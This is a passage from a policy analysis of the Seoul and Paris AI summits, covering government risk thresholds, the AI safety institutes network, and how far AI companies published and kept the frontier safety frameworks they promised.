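On the first day, the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. In the text published by the Australian government, they recognise the particular responsibility of frontier developers and "note" the companies' commitments. This is a weak verb in diplomacy, and it acknowledged the commitments without obliging the leaders to ensure that companies kept them. The leaders also described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, whereas the Bletchley governments had concentrated on the dangers.

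The next day ministers from the same ten countries, another 17 countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The additional countries included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the statement "lacked specificity". This is fair, because the ministers named dangerous capabilities but didn't say what level of any capability would be unacceptable.

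The UK government announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", which made the agreement sound firmer than it was. The ministers planned to work on thresholds together, but they never described them as shared and aimed only at proposals for consideration. They also wanted to identify where a risk becomes severe, whereas each company had promised to state where a severe risk becomes intolerable. A model could therefore reach the ministers' threshold well before its developer considered stopping.

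China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but endorsed neither text. The law firm Freshfields noted its absence from the ministerial statement. The UK government said that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the second day's discussions on safety, but it did not explain why China had not signed. China therefore had not joined the effort to identify risk thresholds, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had promised to stop at certain thresholds.

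### Whether governments ever agreed shared thresholds

There is no sign that governments set thresholds for advanced AI, either before the Paris summit or since. They did consult experts through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which ran a public consultation and a survey on thresholds in the autumn of 2024. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take the survey, and 166 did. The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and authorities can enforce, which the companies at Seoul had not offered.

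Participants also warned that conflicts of interest may lead a company to underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below its own threshold. Most thought a company should disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but they disagreed on what else it should do, how to justify a threshold, and how many there should be. When the results appeared in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still considered it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. They acknowledge that the questionnaire never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are.

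Before the Paris summit, some experts had argued that governments should act despite the uncertainty. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed that governments adopt interim thresholds and improve them over time. These would cover a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code, and would also limit the computing power used in training. The paper argued that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than having no standards while waiting for certainty. Governments were far apart even on computing power, the simplest measure. President Biden's executive order had set the American threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

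The Seoul ministers' plan came up in Paris on 7 February 2025, at a two-hour official side event that the OECD and the British institute organised. The event's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentions the ministers' ambition but lists only introductions and two expert panels, with no item for a decision by governments.

Some of the discussion was about whether AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session on the OECD's website, explains that American regulators want the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for AI because frontier systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and people can use the systems for almost anything. Others objected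 that nuclear power was also new when that industry began to discuss thresholds. The session left the organisers with several open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

In September 2026 governments were still treating thresholds as future work. Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called on UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States and China did not join them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wants governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and to build on the companies' voluntary promises. The companies have gone further than governments. Nine of twelve leading companies have set thresholds,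 though with no common benchmark, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times.

The young science of testing is a good explanation for why governments did not agree on numerical thresholds, but a weaker one for why they did not agree on a description of the dangers. Ministers had already written part of that description in Seoul, naming help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. Participants in the Paris session also observed that company frameworks often cover the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and models that act autonomously. An agreement on those dangers that left the thresholds for later looks achievable, though its value without them is less certain.

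Governments' failure to agree on thresholds also weakened the company commitments. Under paragraph II, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. If governments had agreed on thresholds, the companies would already have said they intended to follow them, although a company might have argued that a non-binding text did not count as an agreement under the clause. Without an agreement, the clause has had little to apply to, and each company has continued to choose its own thresholds.

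### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments did carry out their plan to link the institutes, which the leaders had set out in a Statement of Intent attached to the Seoul Declaration. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco. Kenya joined although it had endorsed only the ministerial statement. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Statement of Intent but were not founding members.

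The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to share research, develop common testing methods, find similar ways of interpreting test results, and help countries with less expertise take part. The network's mission statement (2024) says members may run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, "as appropriate". It does not oblige them to share any results, and the network has no power over companies.

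In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the renaming to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name could mean that members wanted to distance themselves from the safety agenda, but all ten stayed and continued their work.

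The members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first best-practice guidance, mainly for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look harmless. If evaluators had used such guidance in the Larkfield example, the company would have found it harder to get a lower ratio by shortening the test, but the guidance would not have established whether doubling the students' success was too much.

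The network is the clearest case of a promise made in Seoul that led to something new. Its mission statement explicitly builds on the Statement of Intent, and it launched within six months of the summit. The British and American institutes were already working together, so their cooperation would very probably have continued without the summit. The summit is more likely to have made a difference for the other members, several of which had only recently set up an institute or did not yet have one in May 2024.

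## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the turn to growth

France and India chaired the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France named it the AI Action Summit, a change from Britain's AI Safety Summit. It was also much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due at the summit, but the leaders talked mostly about investment, electricity and competition. In the same week, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on AI liability. Paris is therefore the first summit that could plausibly have caused deregulation.

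### What France added to the agenda

President Emmanuel Macron decided after Bletchley, more than a year in advance, to hold the summit. His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, explained the plan to French legislators on 5 February. According to the record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she wanted to make AI more concrete by showing its uses in health care, industry and education. She also acknowledged a "clear economic objective" of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI.

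The summit's programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The dangers that had dominated Bletchley now came mainly under trust. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers involved more than 700 participants in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Respondents said they wanted to help design and govern AI rather than be "passive consumers" of it.

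France had its own reasons for some of the new topics. Governments had never discussed AI's energy use at a summit before. The environmental worry was real, since Bouverot herself called the technology's current path unsustainable, but France also had electricity to sell. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors that they had only to "plug, baby, plug". He said that nuclear plants generate more than 75% of French electricity, and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before and had 35 sites ready for data centres.

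Private investors, French and foreign, confirmed €109 billion of investment in France at the summit. Governments and companies also backed Current AI, a foundation that funds open models and other public-interest projects. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025) records the AI minister, Clara Chappaz, telling legislators in March that the foundation started with €400 million. The private investment was about 270 times as large. This gap is a fair indication of the hosts' priorities, although nobody expected a foundation to match the cost of data centres.

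France very probably broadened the agenda during 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and the news of January 2025 then gave the speeches a more competitive tone. The chairman opened the February hearing with Stargate, a $500 billion private investment plan that Trump had announced, and with DeepSeek's cheap new model. One legislator wondered whether the word "efficient" in the title of a round table came from the government efficiency department that Elon Musk ran for Trump. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous fortnight. She had an interest in saying so, but the organisers had consulted 800 organisations, which they could not have done in two weeks.

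### What the Paris statement contains

The governments endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they set six priorities:

- wider access to AI;
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on jobs;
- sustainability;
- international cooperation.

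The signatories of the Paris statement also welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories for AI's effects on work. Neither initiative includes commitments from the companies that develop frontier AI.

Safety gets one short paragraph. The governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation. They wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", using the same weak verb as the leaders in Seoul. They did not ask which companies had published the frameworks due that week or mention the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated information. They left out biological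 weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control, which had all appeared in the earlier texts.

The governments did not call for looser rules in the statement either. They wanted innovation to thrive, but they also wanted more dialogue on governance and reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel at the United Nations. Any evidence of a turn to deregulation is in the summit speeches and in decisions that governments took elsewhere.

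The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 58 countries, including China, India and the Vatican, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the number of countries at 61. On either count, about twice as many countries endorsed the statement as the Bletchley Declaration, and the new endorsers included Cambodia, Djibouti, Senegal and Uruguay.

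EU governments had the text of the summit statement before the leaders met in Paris. The Council of the European Union circulated it on 7 February as the statement "to be adopted" there, in a note titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The speeches of 10 and 11 February therefore probably had little effect on the wording.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

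The British government agreed with much of the statement but objected that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security".

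Ministers kept to the explanation that Britain had refused to sign because the statement did too little. In July, after a question in the House of Lords, the heritage minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated it almost word for word in a letter. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that the government still wanted to introduce AI legislation.

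This is partly believable. Britain had built its own summit around severe risks, and three days after the Paris summit it renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute. But the statement was not binding, so Britain could have signed it and asked for more on security at the next summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

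Many people suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington. A government spokesperson denied it, saying the decision was "not about the U.S." and that he "wasn't aware" of the American reason for refusing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). No published document shows whether the suspicion was correct.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to explain why it did not sign the Paris declaration. Journalists mostly took its reasons from Vice President JD Vance's speech, as Hallam (2025) did in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* for the German broadcaster DW. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, had expected the refusal because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not the new administration's vocabulary. If she is right, the Americans objected more to the declaration's language about equality and the climate than to the little it contained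 about safety. A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the declaration issued at the New Delhi summit.

### What Vance and Macron said about regulation

Vance began by saying that his subject was the opportunities of AI, and that safety had been the title of an earlier conference. He made four points (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*): American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He later said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

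He also invited governments to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", but said America "cannot and will not accept" that foreign governments might regulate its technology companies more strictly. His European examples were the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He asked Europeans for a regulatory regime that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", but did not use the AI Act as an example.

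Vance's most serious argument was that the people who demand safety rules most aggressively are very often established companies, so politicians should ask whether the rules protect the public or the incumbents. This suspicion has some basis, since compliance costs burden small firms more and the largest developers did want the Bletchley summit. But few small firms can afford to build frontier AI, so a rule limited to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups. The harms Vance discussed, such as an image generator drawing a black George Washington, also have little to do with the severe risks that governments named at Bletchley.

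Macron had told investors the evening before that Europe was "too slow" and had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". His model was the restoration of Notre-Dame, which builders completed on a tight schedule after the 2019 fire: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver." He said France would apply this approach to data centres and to authorisations for bringing AI to market. He also called the summit "a wake-up call for our European strategy", which he expected European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to present the next day.

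Much of this had nothing to do with AI safety. A faster building permit for a data centre doesn't change what an AI developer has to test. But faster market authorisation could mean either quicker decisions by officials or fewer requirements, and Macron did not say which. He also promised to keep protecting copyright and children.

On 11 February, shortly after Vance's speech, Macron said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," which the Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025) called an apparent rebuff to Vance. Hallam reported that in his closing address Macron again favoured cutting red tape but argued that people would reject AI they could not trust. Von der Leyen also planned to reduce bureaucracy. The Europeans wanted simpler rules, while the Americans wanted Europe to leave their companies alone, but both could call their aim less regulation.

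### The dates before and during the summit

| Date | Event | Effect on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Mario Draghi delivers his report on European competitiveness | None directly; urges simpler EU rules |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | Removes the order that required developers to report safety tests |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a replacement order | Starts a review of measures taken under Biden's order and calls for an AI action plan |
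| 29 January 2025 | The Commission publishes its Competitiveness Compass | None directly; plans to cut companies' paperwork |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans in the EU's AI Act take effect | Stricter |
| 10 February 2025 | Macron promises investors simpler rules | None directly |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks; governments adopt the Paris statement; the Commission's work programme lists the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal | Abandons a proposed law |

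The American decisions did not result from the summit. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on his first day back in office, three weeks before the summit. Vance was describing an existing policy when he told the summit that the administration was developing its action plan under "the president's recent executive order".

In Europe the change began with a report that Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the Commission's request. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States partly because its companies faced too many complicated rules, including digital ones. Twelve days before the summit opened, the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, which turned his advice into a programme. It aimed to cut the administrative burden by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones.

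The AI Liability Directive is the only item in the table that could make Paris look like a direct cause. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the harm. Without those powers, a victim may have to prove what went wrong inside a system that only its developer can examine. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, though the directive would not have required anyone to test a model.

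The Commission's work programme is dated 11 February, the day Vance attacked European regulation. His speech that morning is very unlikely to have prompted the directive's withdrawal, because a work programme passes through many departments before the commissioners adopt it. The Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among legislators, and did not cite the summit. It also withdrew other stalled proposals, including one on online privacy from 2017, and said it would consider whether to try a different approach to AI liability.

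The prospect of the summit could still have influenced the decision. Von der Leyen had known for months that she would have to speak in Paris, and Commission officials may have wanted her to arrive with evidence that Europe was cutting red tape. Showing this would require an earlier draft of the work programme that did not include the withdrawal, or testimony from somebody who worked on it. Without either, the Draghi report and two years of deadlock explain the decision well enough.

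### Whether Paris drove the turn or gave it a stage

Some observers credited the summit, or at least its most famous speech, with a much larger effect. On the day of the speech, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which claimed that the speech had "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), written from Paris, argued that EU leaders had made clear at the summit that their major focus was now competition, not safety.

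French officials' statements partly support this view. With his "wake-up call", Macron claimed that the summit would change European policy, and Chappaz told the Assemblée nationale that it had given the EU new momentum. Von der Leyen used the summit to announce a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €50 billion of public money. The hosts wanted their summit to have mattered, but they were at least specific about what it was supposed to change.

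The order of the speeches is evidence against crediting Vance with the turn to growth. Macron promised simplification the evening before Vance spoke, and Vance himself welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations already under way. In March, Chappaz said the EU had "reiterated" its wish to simplify, which suggests the wish was not new. She also defended the AI Act as a tool for fair competition and promised to apply it in a way that favoured innovation.

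According to the Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*, Trump's repeal had increased the pressure on the EU to take a lighter approach that would keep its companies competitive. Companies also applied pressure, though not all of them asked for rules to be repealed. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told French legislators a week before the summit that unstable European rules, particularly on AI, were holding back investment in data centres. He expected investment to pick up once the rules had settled.

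The evidence best fits the view that the Paris summit publicized a turn to growth that had already happened. The summit may still have made it politically easier to propose the later Digital Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. Macron repeated the Commission's plan in front of investors who had just confirmed €109 billion for France, and a promise like that is awkward to break. The summit came too late to influence the American repeal or the Liability Directive.

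### Too narrow an agenda or a missed opportunity

Many participants would have said that Paris corrected the summits' agenda rather than promoted deregulation. In their view, a few rich countries had written that agenda around dangers that might come later, while most countries worried about having no AI industry, no data centres and no say. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, warned the summit against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, had told legislators that the world had barely debated the divide between North and South, even though workers in poor countries label much of the data companies use to train their models.

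The list of signatories and the planning that preceded Trump's return both support this reading. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* (2025), three academics from its Institute for Ethics in AI also welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on safety but were disappointed with the summit's results on governance. These views are compatible because a broader agenda need not produce weaker commitments. Governments could have agreed on binding rules for AI at work, for example, but did not.

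People who worry about the most capable models were more disappointed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, voiced similar concerns. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, wrote from the summit that policymakers seemed unable to grasp how soon powerful systems could arrive. Vance had questioned the motives of established developers such as Anthropic, but whatever Amodei's motives, the governments left Paris without the risk threshold proposals they had planned in Seoul.

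The hosts disputed that the summit had failed. Chappaz called it an "immense success" that had brought together researchers, companies and countries without large AI developers, because, she said, a few big firms should not control the technology's development. She described Paris as a first step and hoped to win Britain over. According to the Assemblée nationale, she also told legislators that the joint declaration aimed to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive areas. The Paris statement has no such provision.

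Her defence explains why France invited more countries and added more subjects, but not why the severe risks had to be left out. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed in Paris, and nine months earlier they had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which had passages on severe risks. They had shown that they would accept such language, and one more sentence on those risks would have left plenty of room for jobs, energy and access.

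## Which companies kept their Seoul promises

Judging whether a company kept its Seoul promises means checking whether it published a safety framework, whether the framework contains what the company promised, and whether the company follows it. Anyone can check whether a framework was published, but comparing its contents with the promises takes careful reading and some judgement. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework without seeing its internal records.

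### Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework

The table compares METR's public list a month after the Paris summit, the deadline for the frameworks, with the same list at the end of 2025. The last column marks the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | 14 March 2025 | 6 December 2025 | By July 2026 |
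|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Published | Published | |
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Updated |
| Cohere | Published | Published | |
| G42 | Published | Published | |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Published | Updated |
| Magic | Published | Published | |
| Meta | Published | Published | Updated |
| Microsoft | Published | Published | |
| Naver | Published | Published | |
| OpenAI | Published | Published | Updated |
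| xAI | Draft only | Published | Updated |
| Nvidia | None | Published | |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Summary of existing practices | |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for on-device AI | Framework for on-device AI | |
| 01.ai | None | None | |
| Inflection AI | None | None | |
| MiniMax | None | None | |
| Mistral AI | None | None | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None | |
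| Zhipu.ai | None | None | |

At most ten companies had a finished framework when the summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nvidia had signed only three days earlier and had published nothing by 14 March, though METR included its framework in an analysis later that month. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter standard and announced a week after the summit that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Its press release appeared in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

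The total then stopped growing, with METR counting 12 frameworks in both March and December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the other eight signatories failed to honour their commitment. METR treats two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, differently because each published a document, though neither document is a full framework for severe risks. Zhang and colleagues first counted eight in November 2025 and kept that figure in their June 2026 version, but they rely on METR's December 2025 list. The count is therefore firm only up to that month, because the list would not include a company that published its first framework in 2026.

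Some of the eight could argue that they had nothing to publish, because the commitments concern frontier models and a company whose models are well behind the best may have no severe risks to manage. This is a fair point about AI that runs on a Samsung phone. But Naver and Cohere also trail the leading developers, and both published frameworks. Each signatory also knew roughly how its models compared when it signed.

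None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. However, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar domestic commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They promised to assess models before release and test them throughout their life cycles. Chinese regulators also require security assessments before companies release many generative AI services to the public, although these assessments mainly cover content rather than catastrophic risks. Chinese companies may therefore test more than the lack of published frameworks suggests, but they disclose little. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

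Mistral and IBM may have frameworks that the public cannot see. Both signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Code requires developers of the riskiest models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If the two companies shared their frameworks only with officials, they would still not have kept their promise to publish them.

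The Seoul summit very probably increased the number of frameworks. Anthropic had published the first before the summit, in September 2023. METR's August 2024 analysis covered three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and its March 2025 analysis covered nine more. So many companies are unlikely to have acted by chance just before a deadline they had all accepted, and no newcomers followed during the rest of 2025, which also suggests that the deadline mattered. The 2026 updates are harder to credit to Seoul, because the Future of Life Institute notes that companies made them as American and European legal deadlines approached.

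### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed study of the documents comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to those they considered more important.

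The criteria fall into four groups, each counting for a quarter of the total. Identification covers how a company finds risks. Analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Treatment covers safeguards and monitoring. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
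| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
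| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

For example, companies are scored on whether they have stated the most risk they are willing to accept for every type of danger they cover. A company could do this by describing a scenario or giving a number of deaths. The possible scores are 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% (an exemplary answer).

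Meta received 75% because it listed outcomes it must prevent for each type of danger, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI received 50%. It set a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind received 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

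A company that adopted the best passage any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the gap therefore comes from companies' choices, since another company had already written a better passage. This is especially true of governance, where the best passages together would score 75%. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies can copy them. The best passages on analysis would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

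The study also grades companies on things they didn't promise in Seoul, such as appointing a chief risk officer, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. But some criteria closely match the Seoul text. Companies promised to state thresholds, and all 12 frameworks contain some form of threshold. Eight of them scored 10% or less for thresholds with numbers, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which don't specify how much help to a would-be attacker is too much.

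The companies did worse on their promise to stop developing or releasing a model whose risks are too high, and most of their frameworks commit them to less than they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50% on the matching criterion, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The wording varied a lot even among the top four. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its highest level of danger, while xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

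The study has several limits, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main ones. They scored only documents, so a careless company that writes well could outscore a careful one that writes little. They checked whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold so high that no model would cross it. They also deliberately compared a very young industry with much older ones, because they think the public may expect similar assurances from both.

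The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI's scores for individual passages, published with quotations and reasons, are more useful than the overall ranking.

### Frameworks that became weaker

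Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could compare versions. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards. The final August version omits this commitment and says only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of what it publishes. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the final version says only that it "may" do so.

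Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release, as new tests and threats emerged. Under the next version of its safety policy, it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the later one mentions only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of competitors' models.

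The companies may have had good reasons for the changes. A threshold that looked precise in February could have proved impossible to measure, and a company can simplify a public document without changing what its staff do. Google DeepMind's newer framework also covers all four types of danger that SaferAI looked for, which no other company's framework did. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker passages.

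Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approaches only if they publish the changes and give their reasons. Posting a new version meets the first condition, since anyone with both versions can find the differences, but the company must also explain why it made the changes.

Anthropic did better by that test, although its retreat was much larger. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, and published a long explanation. A large retreat with an explanation therefore complies better with the Seoul clause than a small edit without one, which is a serious weakness if the clause is meant to limit risk.

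Frequent revisions also make compliance harder to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. To decide whether the company broke its rules with a particular model, a critic must first find out which version applied at the time.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul promises is against Google. On 25 March 2025, Google released a public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental. On 16 April, 22 days later, it published a model card, which is a short document about a model's abilities, limits and test results. It published a fuller account of its safety tests on 28 April.

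At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the British AI Security Institute was among the outsiders who had tested the model. It told Time magazine, which reported the letter, that the institute had received the model only after its release. (Some press reports placed the Seoul summit in February 2024. AGORA dates the commitments to 21 May.)

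Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on which paragraph of them is considered. Paragraph I required it to assess the model's risks before release. Google said its models go through rigorous safety checks during development, and nothing public contradicts this, but it released the results too late for outsiders to confirm when it had them. Paragraphs II and III require thresholds and planned safeguards, and Google already had a framework with both, though some of its terms were vague. Google would have broken paragraph IV only if it released a model whose risks it judged to be above its thresholds, and there is no public evidence that it did. The letter did not complain about paragraphs V and VI, which cover investment and internal responsibilities.

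The critics' best case rests on Paragraph VII, which covers telling the public how a company is carrying out its commitments. For three weeks, people could use the model but could not read what Google had found about its dangers. The paragraph sets no deadline, so Google can say that it kept the promise but was slow. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence. If a model that anyone can use does not count as deployed, a company could postpone its report for as long as it kept the label.

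Paragraph VIII required Google to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. Google had given at least a partial explanation by August. The British institute's late access was not itself a breach, because no company promised in Seoul to let a government test a model before release. The Bletchley statement on testing had not obliged companies to do so either.

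Google probably kept its promises as literally worded, though it was late with the two that concern openness. The parliamentarians' case is stronger when the commitments are judged by their purpose. Publishing safety results helps most while customers and officials are still deciding whether to trust a model, and many customers were already using Google's by 16 April.

xAI's conduct in the same year is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The draft framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of cyber-attack skills exceeded them. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. The draft was not yet binding even by xAI's own standards, so this does not prove a breach of paragraph IV. It does look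 very much like a company removing a limit after its model had passed it.

That autumn, the Future of Life Institute recorded that xAI had published its framework and "substantially implemented" it. The institute relied on xAI's own survey answers, which are a poor substitute for an outside check. It could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented their frameworks.

### Accusations in 2026

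By 2026 critics' complaints had shifted from late reports toward rewritten promises. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of the four had been among the best on the promise to stop in SaferAI's study the year before.

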